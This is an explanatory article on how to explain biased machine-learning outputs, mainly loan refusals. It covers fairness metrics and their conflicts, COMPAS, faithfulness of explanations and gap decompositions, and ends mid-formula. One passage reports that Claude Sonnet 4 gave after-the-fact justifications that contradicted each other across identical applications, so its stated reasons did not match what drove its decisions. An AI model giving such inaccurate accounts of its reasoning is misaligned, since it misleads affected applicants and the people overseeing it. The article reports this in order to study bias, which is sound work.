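# Explaining why a model produced a biased output when the model and the definition of bias both change

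## What is a biased output, and what would explain it?

Explaining a biased output means saying why a machine learning system treated a person or group as it did, in terms that bear on whether the treatment was biased. In a typical case, a bank's system rejects a woman's loan application, and she suspects that her race played a part. A good explanation has to describe accurately how the system worked and address a specific definition of bias. Both the system and the definition can change after the rejection. Banks retrain or replace their models, applicants and the economy change, and lawmakers, courts and engineers revise the standard, meaning the definition of bias that people use to judge an output at a given time and place.

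The model in her case is a mathematical function that takes in facts about an applicant (her income, debts, credit history and postcode) and returns a number or a verdict. The facts are the model's input features and the result is its output. The model's parameters are numbers that determine how much each feature counts and how the features combine. During training, a learning algorithm compares the model's predictions of which past borrowers would repay with what happened, and adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, also get their parameters from examples, but they have billions of them, and both their input and output are text. A bank can give such a model a written application and ask it to approve or reject it.

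A protected attribute is a trait such as race, sex, age, religion or disability on which the law or some other standard forbids or limits differences in treatment. A model can still produce biased outputs after a protected attribute is deleted from its input features, because another feature can act as a proxy, meaning that it stands in for the attribute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes a lender whose training data contain no racial labels. The lender's model learns that ZIP code predicts repayment. Because of housing segregation, ZIP code also correlates with race, so the model may reject much the same Black borrowers as a model that used race openly. *On Explaining Unfairness* (Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues, 2024) gives other examples of proxies, such as personality tests for disability and résumé keywords for gender.

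### What the charge of bias rests on

The applicant can learn very little from the refusal alone. Lenders turn down people of every race, and even a sound model is wrong about some individuals. Suppose a model estimates a 70 per cent chance of default for each of ten applicants, the bank refuses them all, and seven would have defaulted. The estimate was accurate, but three people who would have repaid got no loan. To show that her refusal was biased, the applicant needs something to compare it with.

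She might look for a white applicant like her who got the loan. Treating like cases alike is an old principle of fairness, but somebody has to decide what makes two cases alike. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Black applicant had the lower income. One response is that income matters to a lender, so the different treatment doesn't show unfairness. Another is that in a society with a history of discrimination, a lower income is part of what it is to be Black, so requiring equal incomes removes some of what the comparison was meant to detect. Philosophers who regard race as a social construction tend towards the second view, which data about the two applicants cannot refute.

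Or she could compare groups. If the bank approves a smaller share of Black applicants than of white ones, the difference is the selection-rate gap. She could also compare other rates, such as how often the model turns down good borrowers in each group, but the definitions of fairness built on these rates conflict.

The remaining option is to compare how she was treated with how she would have been treated under another description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* supports this comparison with the example of a workplace that employs only women. An employer who fires one of them because she is a woman seems to discriminate, even though there is no man on the staff whom he treats better. We compare his treatment of her with how he would have treated her if she had been a man. If he also employs men, how he treats them is evidence of how he would have treated her.

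Researchers can change the description of a case and run it again with software, but not with an employer. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Biases in the Blind Spot* with Claude Sonnet 4, a language model that Anthropic released in 2025. They gave it pairs of loan applications that were identical except for a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. In some pairs, the model approved one version and rejected the other. A single difference could be due to chance, since a language model may answer the same text differently on different runs. Over 2,500 applications, however, the model approved the versions with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, far more than chance would produce.

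Asking what would have happened "but for" someone's race is harder than editing a sentence, because other facts about her, such as her address or salary, might have been different too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry credits the philosopher Lily Hu with observing that this threatens to make the test circular, because one must first decide which facts belong to the trait and which to hold constant, and that is close to deciding what discrimination is. The test also fails when two causes are each enough to produce the outcome. Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan because of her race, but would have refused her anyway because of her debts. She would not have had the loan even if her race had been different, so by this test the bank did not discriminate, though most people would say it did.

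The Encyclopedia's survey of algorithmic fairness lists several complaints that don't depend on comparison, including that a model is inaccurate, that it judges a person by generalisations about her group, or that nobody can understand how it works. In its example of inaccuracy, every borrower named Jamila in the training set happened to default. The next Jamila may be an excellent credit risk and have good reason to feel wronged. If the name turns out to correlate with race, however, her complaint becomes a comparative one.

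### Descriptive and normative bias

In the religion experiment, Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean a systematic shift in decisions caused by the presence or absence of some attribute, and they leave open whether the shift is wrong. This is bias in the descriptive sense. By that definition, every working loan model is biased against people with low incomes, as the bank intends. *Bias in Machine Learning* (2020) points out that the purpose of such a system is to tell applicants apart, and that rejecting people for low income is technically the same operation as rejecting them for their ethnicity. The two differ in that one is judged unfair. Bias in the normative sense includes this judgement and means a shift that is wrong.

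People can agree on every descriptive fact about an output and still disagree on the normative question of whether it is biased. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias*, a philosophical paper, gives a hypothetical example in which a bank's algorithm grants fewer loans to members of an ethnic minority, but the disparity disappears after controlling for income, assets, education and credit history. Members of the minority do worse on those measures because of discrimination in schools, housing and jobs, and they are less likely to repay. Some people will call the algorithm unbiased because it estimates repayment accurately, while others will call it biased because it widens an inequality created by injustice. Inspecting the algorithm's internals would not resolve this disagreement, since neither side is mistaken about what the algorithm does.

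The paper argues that in law, policy and activism, to call an algorithm biased is to demand on moral grounds that someone repair it, compensate people or restrict its use. It holds that such a demand is legitimate only if nobody could reasonably disagree with it. The paper considers reserving "biased" for neutral description but rejects this, partly because listeners would hear an accusation anyway and partly because a neutral word might weaken the social norm against discrimination. The worry about listeners is fair, but the proposed test probably does little to settle the dispute, since people who disagree about the bank are likely to disagree about whose disagreement is reasonable. An explanation still has to start with the descriptive sense, because one can trace the causes of a shift only after someone has specified it. Judging whether the shift is wrong is a further step that requires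 a standard.

Whether a language model's output is biased also depends on what the user asked. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) tests models on matched prompts about the same scenario, one asking who is likely to be selected and the other who should be. If selection in the real world favours men, an answer that gives women and men equal prospects may be right for the "should" question and wrong for the "likely" question. A model that always gives them equal prospects would therefore appear unbiased in a test that asked only "should" questions.

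### Why this output, why this gap, why the change

Someone who asks for an explanation of bias may want to know why the system gave this output, why there is a gap between groups, or why the output or the gap has changed. The answers to these questions can be very different, even for a very simple model. Suppose the bank approves everyone who earns £45,000 or more and refuses everyone else, and the applicant earns £30,000.

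She was refused the loan because £30,000 is less than £45,000, and that explanation is complete. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) quotes an explanation of this type, in which a borrower learns that she would have received the loan if her income had been £45,000.

Now suppose that 60% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants earn that much. The selection-rate gap is 20 percentage points. The bank's threshold and the spread of incomes in each group explain this gap, rather than the applicant's own salary. That spread stems from things like schooling and employment, over which the bank has little control.

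Finally, suppose last year's threshold was £28,000, so the same application would have succeeded. Neither of the earlier explanations includes last year's rule, so neither can explain the change. The gap could also have changed under the same rule because different people applied. And a gap that nobody objected to last year may count as unlawful this year because a legislature has rewritten the standard, even if every output is the same.

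Researchers have names for some of these differences. Fragkathoulas and colleagues separate local explanations, which concern a single prediction, from global ones, which describe the overall logic of a model. A global explanation does not by itself explain a gap. In the example, it is the £45,000 rule, which produces a gap only when combined with the applicants' incomes. Hatherley also distinguishes between asking why a patient received one diagnosis and not another that never occurred, and asking why a system gave one diagnosis last year and a different one to a similar patient today. In the second case, the system actually gave both diagnoses, and an explanation has to cover two versions of it.

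If people confuse these questions, a bank can give an answer that is true but irrelevant. "We refused you because of your income" may be correct, but it does not address the suspicion that the bank chose an income threshold that few Black applicants can meet.

### Explaining and justifying

An explanation is an account of what led to a decision, whereas a justification gives reasons for thinking the decision right. A competent loan officer's reasons often serve as both, so the two are easy to confuse. A model may refuse someone a loan because of her postcode when she could not in fact have repaid it, in which case the decision is correct but the explanation is discreditable. A passage can also justify a decision without explaining it. In one pair of applications that Arcuschin and colleagues report, the ratio of debt to income was the same. Claude Sonnet 4 described that ratio as an insurmountable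 concern when it rejected one application and as outweighed by creditworthiness when it approved the other. Either passage would serve as a justification, but neither can explain why the decisions differed, since the finances were identical.

Philosophers disagree about what someone refused a loan should receive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry mentions the factors that weighed most in her case, the changes that would get her a different result, information about the training data, and audits of the system's accuracy. Some defend her claim to an explanation on practical grounds, because she has to see an error to correct it. Others hold that respect for a person requires giving her the reasons whether or not she can use them. An applicant who suspects bias needs more than advice on what to change. Learning that £15,000 more would have secured the loan helps her plan, but it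 doesn't show whether a white applicant would have faced the same requirement.

### Two kinds of opacity

The £45,000 rule is fully transparent, but most models in use are far harder to understand, even for the people who built them. Hatherley uses two definitions from the researcher Anders Søgaard to identify where the difficulty lies. Training opacity means that experts cannot tell, by inspecting a model, how its training data led to its parameters. A learning algorithm can produce a substantially different model when given the same records in a different order. Inference opacity means that experts cannot tell, by inspecting a model, why a given input leads to a given output. The obstacle is the model's size, because nobody can hold millions of interacting numbers in mind at once.

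The applicant faces both kinds of opacity. Inference opacity makes it hard for her to find out what in her file led to the refusal. If it was her postcode, she may also want to know which past loans led the model to mark that postcode down, and training opacity makes that hard to find out. Hatherley adds update opacity, the inability to say why a new version of a model gives a different output from the old one on the same input.

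One way to avoid inference opacity is to use only models simple enough to read, though Fragkathoulas and colleagues note that these may be less accurate when the patterns in the data are complex. The more common approach is post-hoc explanation, which means explaining an output after the fact by probing the model from outside or approximating it with a simpler one. Typically a program alters the input a little at a time, records how the output changes, and estimates which features mattered. The result is an approximation of what the model did, and it can be a poor one. Hatherley cites experiments in which such methods produced reassuring explanations for untrained models, whose outputs reflected no learned patterns.

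### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the output, and plausible if it convinces the person reading it. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion piece about systems that process language, criticizes researchers for routinely confusing the two. It gives the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will rely on reasoning the system never used, which may be worse than having no explanation. A loan refusal letter would mislead a borrower in the same way if it cited a thin credit history when the model had based the refusal on the borrower's postcode.

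Asking people whether an explanation seems right tests only whether it is plausible, not whether it is faithful to how the model reached its output. People who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation. Checking whether explanations improve people's decisions does not test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words in a text when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers that came with highlighted words, and their performance would improve, though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg are equally wary of claims that a model is readable by design. Researchers once treated attention weights, which set how much a language model draws on each word, as a built-in explanation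 of its output, but later studies cast doubt on that.

Faithfulness needs tests of its own, then, and Jacovi and Goldberg find that the existing ones lean on three assumptions:

- Two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. A method that explains two such models differently is therefore unfaithful.
- A model reasons similarly about similar inputs that get similar decisions. Explanations of near-identical applications with the same result should therefore resemble each other.
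- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently. Deleting the parts that an explanation ranks highest should therefore change the decision.

All three assumptions are open to doubt. Two loan models could agree on every application in a town where the rich and the poor live apart, even if one relies on income and the other on postcode. The assumption that inputs contribute independently fails when a lender considers debt in proportion to income, because the effect of each figure then depends on the other. Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse this assumption.

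Jacovi and Goldberg also observe that the tests are much better at refuting a method than at confirming it. Any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so a determined critic will always find an input on which the two differ. Because it is so easy to show that a method is unfaithful, they propose asking how faithful it is instead. A method might be faithful enough for one model or task but useless for another, or reliable only for some neighbourhood of similar inputs. Local reliability matters most to the refused applicant, because she needs to know whether the account of her own refusal is accurate, however the method performs on other people's files.

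## How does the definition of bias decide what needs explaining?

Researchers have turned several standards of bias into formulas, and the same set of decisions can pass some of them and fail others.

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply for a loan. In group A 600 of them would repay, and in group B 400 would. The model does not have group among its inputs. It approves 80% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would not, with these results:

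| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 480 | 320 |
| Would repay, refused | 120 | 80 |
| Would not repay, approved | 80 | 120 |
| Would not repay, refused | 320 | 480 |
| All approved | 560 | 440 |

No real lender has the whole table, because people without a loan have nothing to repay. The example assumes we know whether they would have repaid one.

### Approval rates

If P(approved | A) is the share of group A that the lender approves, the selection-rate gap is:

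selection-rate gap = P(approved | A) − P(approved | B)

Here the gap is 56% − 44%, or 12 percentage points. Demographic parity requires a gap of zero, so by that standard the lender is biased against B.

Explaining the bias then means explaining why the lender approves fewer members of B. As with the £45,000 threshold, the model is only part of the answer. The lender approves 80% of the good borrowers and 20% of the bad ones in each group, so the gap in approval rates is (0.8 − 0.2) × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.12. The first factor, 0.6, measures how sharply the model separates good borrowers from bad. The second, 0.2, is the difference in repayment between the groups, which arose outside the bank. Real gaps have more causes, and dividing a gap among them is a separate problem.

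A rule of thumb from American employment practice uses a ratio instead. Under the four-fifths rule, a selection method is suspect if

P(approved | B) / P(approved | A) < 0.8

The lender fails because its ratio is 0.79, though eight more approvals in group B would have raised it to the 0.8 threshold. The federal hiring guidelines behind this threshold may not last. The US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in a June opinion that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act, and the National Law Review reported that a rule rescinding parts of them was due in November.

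In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) objects to fixed thresholds in general because they flag noise in small groups and miss real disparities in large ones. If only 25 people from each group had applied and the lender had approved 14 and 11, the ratio would again be 0.79, but one more approval in B would raise it to 0.86. With 1,000 applicants in each group, approval rates of 56% and 46% would pass the rule, although chance would almost never produce a gap that wide.

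In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) raise two deeper objections to demographic parity. A lender could satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approved the same percentage of each. It also rules out perfect prediction wherever the groups repay at different rates. A lender that could foresee every default would approve 600 people in A and 400 in B. Its gap would be 20 points and its ratio 0.67, so by this standard it would look more biased than the lender that makes mistakes.

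### Error rates and repayment rates

Hardt and colleagues proposed judging a model by how it treats people whose true outcome is the same. Equal error rates, which they call equalized odds, requires two equations to hold:

P(approved | would repay, A) = P(approved | would repay, B)

P(approved | would not repay, A) = P(approved | would not repay, B)

The lender passes because both sides of the upper equation equal 80% and both sides of the lower one equal 20%. By this standard there is no bias between the groups to explain, although 200 good borrowers did not get a loan and each of them may want a reason. A looser version, equal opportunity, requires only the upper equation.

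If the error rates had differed, an explanation would have to show why the model recognised good borrowers less well in one group. Perhaps the lender had few records of that group, or the features it collected predict repayment less well there. Hardt and colleagues see merit in the definition because it moves the burden of poor prediction from the disadvantaged group to the lender, who can gather better data. In practice, though, checking the equations requires knowing whether refused applicants would have repaid, and a lender's own records don't contain that information.

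Predictive parity requires that those approved turn out well equally often in every group:

P(would repay | approved, A) = P(would repay | approved, B)

In group A, 480 of the 560 approved borrowers repay (85.7%), compared with 320 of 440 (72.7%) in group B. The lender is biased by this standard too, but it is less clear against whom. Someone in group A could complain that approved members of B are worse risks, as if the bank had been more lenient with them. Someone in group B could worry that loan officers will learn to distrust approvals in B and charge those borrowers more. An explanation has to show why approval is weaker evidence of repayment in group B. The model makes mistakes at the same rates in both groups, but B has more borrowers who will default and fewer who will repay, so a larger share of the approvals in B are mistakes.

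All of these definitions depend only on the table of groups, decisions and outcomes. Hardt and colleagues prove that no such test can distinguish some situations that most people would judge differently. A model that relies on income and a model that relies on a proxy for race can produce identical tables. A failed test therefore shows which disparity to explain, but not what caused it.

### Why the definitions conflict

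The lender might hope to keep its equal error rates and achieve predictive parity as well. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why it can't. Four quantities describe each group:

- p is the share of the group who would repay.
- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of those people whom the lender approves.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of the remaining people whom it approves.
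- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of approved people who repay.

They obey an identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

To derive the formula, take a group of N people. The lender approves TPR × p × N good borrowers. It approves (1 − PPV)/PPV bad borrowers for every good one, or TPR × p × N × (1 − PPV)/PPV in total. Dividing this total by the number of bad borrowers in the group, (1 − p) × N, gives FPR.

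For group A the right-hand side is 1.5 × 0.167 × 0.8 = 0.2, and for group B it is 0.667 × 0.375 × 0.8 = 0.2. Both match the 20% in the example. If PPV and TPR are the same in both groups but p is not, then p/(1 − p) differs, so FPR has to differ too, unless the lender never approves a bad borrower or never approves a good one.

Suppose the lender adjusts its model so that 80% of approved borrowers repay in each group, and still approves 80% of the good borrowers. Its false positive rate becomes 30% in A and 13% in B. It now approves 600 people in A and 400 in B, so the ratio of approval rates drops to 0.67. The change achieves predictive parity but makes the error rates unequal and widens the gap in approval rates.

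The groups' different repayment rates explain why there must be some imbalance, but its size also depends on how good the model is. If 95% of approved borrowers in each group repaid, the false positive rates would be about 6% and 3%, a difference of 3.5 points instead of nearly 17.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for models that give each person a probability instead of a verdict. They consider three conditions:

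- Calibration within groups: of the people in a group who get a score of 70%, 70% would repay, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the positive class: people who would repay have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people who would not repay have the same average score in both groups.

Their theorem is that a score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates, meaning the same share of people in each group would repay. To see why, let p be a group's base rate, x the average score of people who would repay, and y the average score of those who would not. The balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to p, so p = px + (1 − p)y, which rearranges to p(1 − x) = (1 − p)y. With p = 0.6 this gives y = 1.5(1 − x), and with p = 0.4 it gives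 y = 0.67(1 − x). Both equations hold only if x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction.

Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal. The theorem applies however the scores are produced, so it covers human loan officers too.

### The COMPAS dispute

These results grew out of an argument about COMPAS, a Northpointe tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have been rated high risk, and Black defendants who did reoffend were about half as likely as their white counterparts to have been rated low risk. Northpointe replied that COMPAS satisfied predictive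 parity, since Black and white defendants rated high risk reoffended at similar rates.

Both sides' figures were correct. Chouldechova reanalysed ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, in which 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Because these base rates differ, the identity she derived implies unequal error rates at any cut-off where predictive parity holds. She found a large imbalance in error rates even at the higher cut-off for "high risk" preferred by some critics, who had blamed the imbalance on ProPublica's lower one.

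There was a disparity to explain by ProPublica's standard but not by Northpointe's, and the difference in base rates partly explains it without any racial rule inside the tool. Some of the difference between those base rates, 51% and 39%, may itself reflect policing. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, note that COMPAS counts a person as having reoffended if the police arrest them again within two years, which includes false arrests and leaves out crimes for which nobody was arrested. The errors can also do harm even if arithmetic explains them. Chouldechova shows that if courts give longer sentences to everyone with a high-risk rating, the extra time that Black defendants who would not reoffend serve on average is proportional to the gap in false positive rates.

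### Definitions about individuals

Someone who has been turned down may care little about averages. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, put the principle of treating like cases alike into mathematical form, as individual fairness:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

d(x, y) is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how different two applicants are for the purpose of the decision. M(x) gives the chances of each outcome for applicant x, and D measures how far apart two applicants' chances are. For a yes-or-no decision, D can be the difference in their chances of approval. If d(x, y) is 0.05, those chances may differ by at most five percentage points. A rule that approves only applicants who earn at least £45,000 breaks this condition, because going from £44,999 to £45,000 raises the chance of a loan from 0 to 100%, unless d is very large for that one-pound difference.

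We can't tell from the table whether the lender with 2,000 applicants is biased in this sense, because it doesn't show which applicants are similar. An investigator would have to find two similar applicants with different results and explain why their results differed. That requires a measure of similarity, and Dwork and colleagues admit that finding one is among the hardest parts of their proposal. They want the measure to be public and open to revision, and expect that a regulator or civil rights organisation would often supply it. Jacobs and Wallach think this understates how disputed similarity is.

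Counterfactual fairness compares an applicant with herself. As Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, define it, the output must be the same as it would have been had she belonged to another group. For someone in group B with features x, this means:

P(Ŷ(B) = approved | x, B) = P(Ŷ(A) = approved | x, B)

Ŷ(A) is the decision that the lender's model would have made if she had belonged to A. Calculating it requires a causal model, which describes what affects what. The investigator first uses her record to infer the background factors that her group did not cause, such as her ability. He then changes her group in the causal model and recalculates everything that group affects, which might include her job and postcode. Finally, he runs the lender's model on the altered record.

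A model can still fail the test after group is removed from its inputs, because other inputs can act as proxies for group. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that charges owners of red cars more because aggressive drivers tend to like red. Members of one race also like red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. The insurer overcharges them even though it never uses race. In a simple linear version of the case, adding race to the inputs fixes the problem, because the model can then separate the two reasons for owning a red car.

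The lender probably fails this test as well. If nothing influences both a person's group and the background factors, those factors have the same distribution in A and B. If group also did not affect the lender's decisions, A and B would have equal selection rates, but they do not. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) argues that the two definitions nearly coincide. The inference would fail if, for example, only the better-off members of A had applied. Even when the two definitions agree, they require different explanations. Explaining a selection-rate gap means accounting for a difference between two groups, while explaining a counterfactual failure means tracing how group membership affected this applicant's result.

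That path can pass through a real difference in repayment. In another example from Kusner and colleagues, prejudiced employers turn down qualified members of a group, who then default because they have no work. A lender that predicts these defaults correctly still violates counterfactual fairness. Kusner and colleagues use this example to answer the impossibility results. They argue that if group membership affects repayment, a lender should aim at the closest thing to repayment that group membership does not affect, rather than at repayment itself. Base rates for that target are equal across groups, so the conflict disappears. However, the lender has to accept more defaults and rely on a causal model that data alone cannot confirm. Two investigators who assume different causal models may reach opposite verdicts on the same refusal.

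### When identical treatment is the wrong answer

Many tests of language models change the group named in a prompt and count any change in the answer as bias. The experiment with religion and loan applications worked this way. This standard is sensible for loans, but for some other questions it penalises correct answers. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 earlier benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, and found that 32 of them defined fairness as identical treatment.

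They built eight benchmarks of their own, each with 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of the questions the right answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them alike. Four benchmarks ask about matters of fact, such as which religious minorities could reasonably claim asylum from a given country. The other four depend on a stated value, for example that an insulting assumption does more harm when it fits a stereotype. Two measures summarise the answers:

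difference awareness = correct distinctions / questions that call for a distinction

contextual awareness = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + distinctions drawn where there should be none)

Guessing would score a third on both difference awareness and contextual awareness. A model that never distinguished between groups would score 0 for difference awareness. One that always singled out a group, and picked the right one whenever there was one, would score 1 for difference awareness but 0.5 for contextual awareness.

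One of the legal questions in the benchmark of Wang and colleagues concerns a clothing shop that forbids its employees to wear anything on their heads. The model must choose which headpiece the shop might refuse to let an interviewee wear, a baseball cap or a hijab. The right answer is the cap, because American law requires employers to make reasonable accommodation for religious practice. A model that answers that neither requires accommodation passes a test of identical treatment, because it treats the two alike, but fails this benchmark.

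That answer needs no explanation by the standard of identical treatment, but by the other standard, someone has to explain why the model ignored a distinction that the law makes. The model may not have learned the rule, or it may have learned it and still avoid distinguishing between religions. Wang and colleagues found that prompting can cause the second problem. When they added instructions such as "Please ensure your answer is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes", difference awareness fell in nearly every case. Models that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation now answered that neither sex was. When instructions encouraged distinctions, models also began to distinguish between groups where they should not have.

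The researchers tested ten models in late 2024. Two of them, Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o, scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on two popular older tests but rarely scored above 0.75 on the new measures. More capable models had better contextual awareness, but not better difference awareness. These models are now old, and multiple-choice questions may not predict how a model behaves in ordinary use. However, the finding that a model can be nearly perfect by one standard and mediocre by another does not depend on how current the models are. The answers to the legal questions follow US law as of 31 December 2024, so a change in the law could make a right answer wrong even if the model stayed the same.

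### Choosing a metric

Jacobs and Wallach propose a reason these disputes last. Social scientists distinguish a construct, such as socioeconomic status, from its operationalisation, the procedure they use to measure it. Income is one measure of socioeconomic status, but it misclassifies a student who earns nothing and comes from a rich family. Fairness is an essentially contested construct, meaning that people understand it in several conflicting ways, and a metric can operationalise at most one of them.

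An argument over two metrics may therefore be about values rather than measurement. In the COMPAS case, predictive parity reflects the view that a score should mean the same thing whoever receives it, while equal error rates reflect the view that no group should suffer more from mistakes. Jacobs and Wallach regard the choice between them as a choice of values, and object that putting it in mathematical terms hides it from the people it affects most. They ask anyone who measures fairness to state which understanding of it they are measuring. Anyone who explains a biased output should likewise state which understanding of bias they are using.

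There is still a good case for choosing one metric in advance. The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues implies that almost every risk score is biased under some definition. If the parties can choose their metric afterwards, the lender in the example will cite its error rates, its critics will cite the ratio of 0.79, and both will be correct. The public measure of similarity that Dwork and colleagues envisage would prevent this, and they argue that it would also free companies from uncertainty about what regulators expect. A fixed metric also lets people compare this year's model with last year's, knowing that any difference in the result did not come from a change of metric.

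A company might satisfy the metric and nothing else. Ferrara describes models that favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so the effects cancel out and approval rates match even though individuals face different rules. A lender can reduce this risk by publishing the full counts for each group, with its best estimate of how refused applicants would have behaved, alongside its chosen metric. Readers who prefer demographic parity, equal error rates or predictive parity can then check whether the model is biased by their own definition. For individual fairness they would also need the applicants' records and a measure of similarity, and for counterfactual fairness a causal model that both sides accept.

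## Can a gap between groups be divided among its causes?

A gap in approval rates can have several causes at once. One group may earn less, the model may penalise its members' postcodes, and the bank's records may understate their incomes. Each cause calls for a different remedy, so a bank or a regulator will want to know how much each contributes to the gap. Several methods divide the gap into parts that are supposed to add up to the whole, but different methods can divide the same gap differently.

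### Different characteristics or different treatment

In 1955 the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to split the difference between two populations' death rates into two parts. One part comes from differences in age between the populations, and the other from differences in death rates among people of the same age. In 1973 the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder, neither of whom cited her, did something similar for wages. Many researchers now call these methods the Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition. However, Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025) show in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* that the versions coincide only when the outcome is yes or no, the characteristics come in categories, and the analyst fits ordinary linear regressions.

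Kitagawa's version suits the lender from the previous section, whose selection-rate gap is 12 points. Sort the applicants into categories, and for each category k let s be the share of a group that falls into it and r the share of those people whom the lender approves. Then:

gap = Σ (average r) × (s in A − s in B) + Σ (average s) × (r in A − r in B)

Each sum runs over all the categories, and "average" means the average of the two groups' figures. The left-hand sum is the part of the gap due to different characteristics, which economists call the explained part. The right-hand sum is the part due to different treatment of the same characteristics, which they call the unexplained part.

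The lender's categories are people who would repay (60% of A and 40% of B) and people who would not. It approves 80% of the good borrowers and 20% of the bad ones in both groups, so the two parts are:

characteristics: 0.8 × (0.6 − 0.4) + 0.2 × (0.4 − 0.6) = 0.12

treatment: 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.8) + 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.2) = 0

The entire 12-point gap comes from different repayment rates. If the lender had approved only 70% of the good borrowers in B, the gap would have been 16 points, with 11 from repayment rates and 5 from treatment.

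Oaxaca and Blinder used regression, which also handles characteristics that vary continuously, such as years of schooling. An analyst fits a straight line to each group's wages, with intercept a and slope b. If x is a group's average schooling, the gap in average wages is:

b(A) × [x(A) − x(B)] + [b(A) − b(B)] × x(B) + a(A) − a(B)

The term before the first plus sign is the explained part, and the rest is the unexplained part. Oaxaca, who studied women's wages, interpreted the unexplained part as discrimination. That can be a mistake, because the unexplained part also contains the effect of anything the analyst left out. David Card and Alan Krueger found that better schools for Black men born in the American South between 1915 and 1966 raised the return on each year of their education. Some of the apparent difference in how employers treated a year of schooling was therefore due to differences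 in school quality.

The explained part may contain discrimination too. If an analyst uses a model's own input features as the characteristics, and group is not one of them, an exact decomposition will attribute the whole gap to characteristics, because the model treats identical inputs identically. For example, if a bank refused everyone from the neighbourhoods where members of B live, the decomposition would attribute the whole gap to postcode. The calculation for the lender is more informative because repayment is not one of the model's inputs, but it does not show why fewer people in B would repay.

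### The choice of reference group

Kitagawa's formula averages the two groups' figures, but an analyst could instead use one group as the reference. In the example with the 16-point gap, using A's approval rates attributes 12 points to characteristics and 4 to treatment, while using B's attributes 10 to characteristics and 6 to treatment. The results differ because a good repayment record raises the approval rate more in A than in B.

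Economists have known since Oaxaca's original paper that the result can depend on which group is used as the reference. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) found that this choice can reverse a conclusion. The paper compared deaths among men and women in intensive care, using measurements such as heart rate and temperature on admission. In one set of patients with moderately raised heart rates, men's death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher. Differences in the measurements accounted for 2.1 of those points when women were the reference, which suggests that the men arrived in worse condition. When men were the reference, the measurements accounted for −0.7 points, which was not reliably different from zero and suggests that the men did not arrive in worse condition.

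Better models did not solve the problem. The explained or unexplained part changed sign in 27 of 139 subsets of the patients with linear regression, and in 76 with TabPFN, a neural network pretrained to make predictions from tables. Many of these reversals could be noise, but 19 of TabPFN's were statistically significant at the 5% level, compared with two for linear regression.

Koh (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups*, extends the method to any predictive model and averages the results from the two reference groups, giving a single figure that does not depend on which group the analyst chooses as the reference. Quintero and colleagues object that if one result is positive and the other negative, the average hides the disagreement, and they recommend always reporting both. That seems safer when someone may use the figure to accuse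 or clear a bank.

### Sharing a gap among features

Kitagawa's formula gives one figure for all the characteristics together. Researchers often use the Shapley value to divide a gap among individual features. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of a joint effort. Each contributor gets the average of what it adds over all the orders in which the contributors could join.

Suppose a bank scores applicants with this rule:

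score = 2 × income + 1 × postcode index

On average, group A is 1 unit ahead of group B on income and 3 units ahead on the postcode index, so its average score is 5 points higher. Those 5 points can be divided by replacing B's averages with A's, one feature at a time. Replacing income adds 2 points and replacing postcode adds 3, whichever goes first, so these are their shares of the gap.

The order made no difference because the rule simply adds the features up. Suppose instead that the score is income multiplied by the postcode index, that everyone in B has a 1 for both, and that everyone in A has an income of 2 and an index of 4. The scores are 8 and 1, a gap of 7. Income adds 1 point if it goes first but 4 if it goes last, so its share is 2.5. Postcode adds 3 if it goes first and 6 if it goes last, so its share is 4.5. For n features, the share of feature k is:

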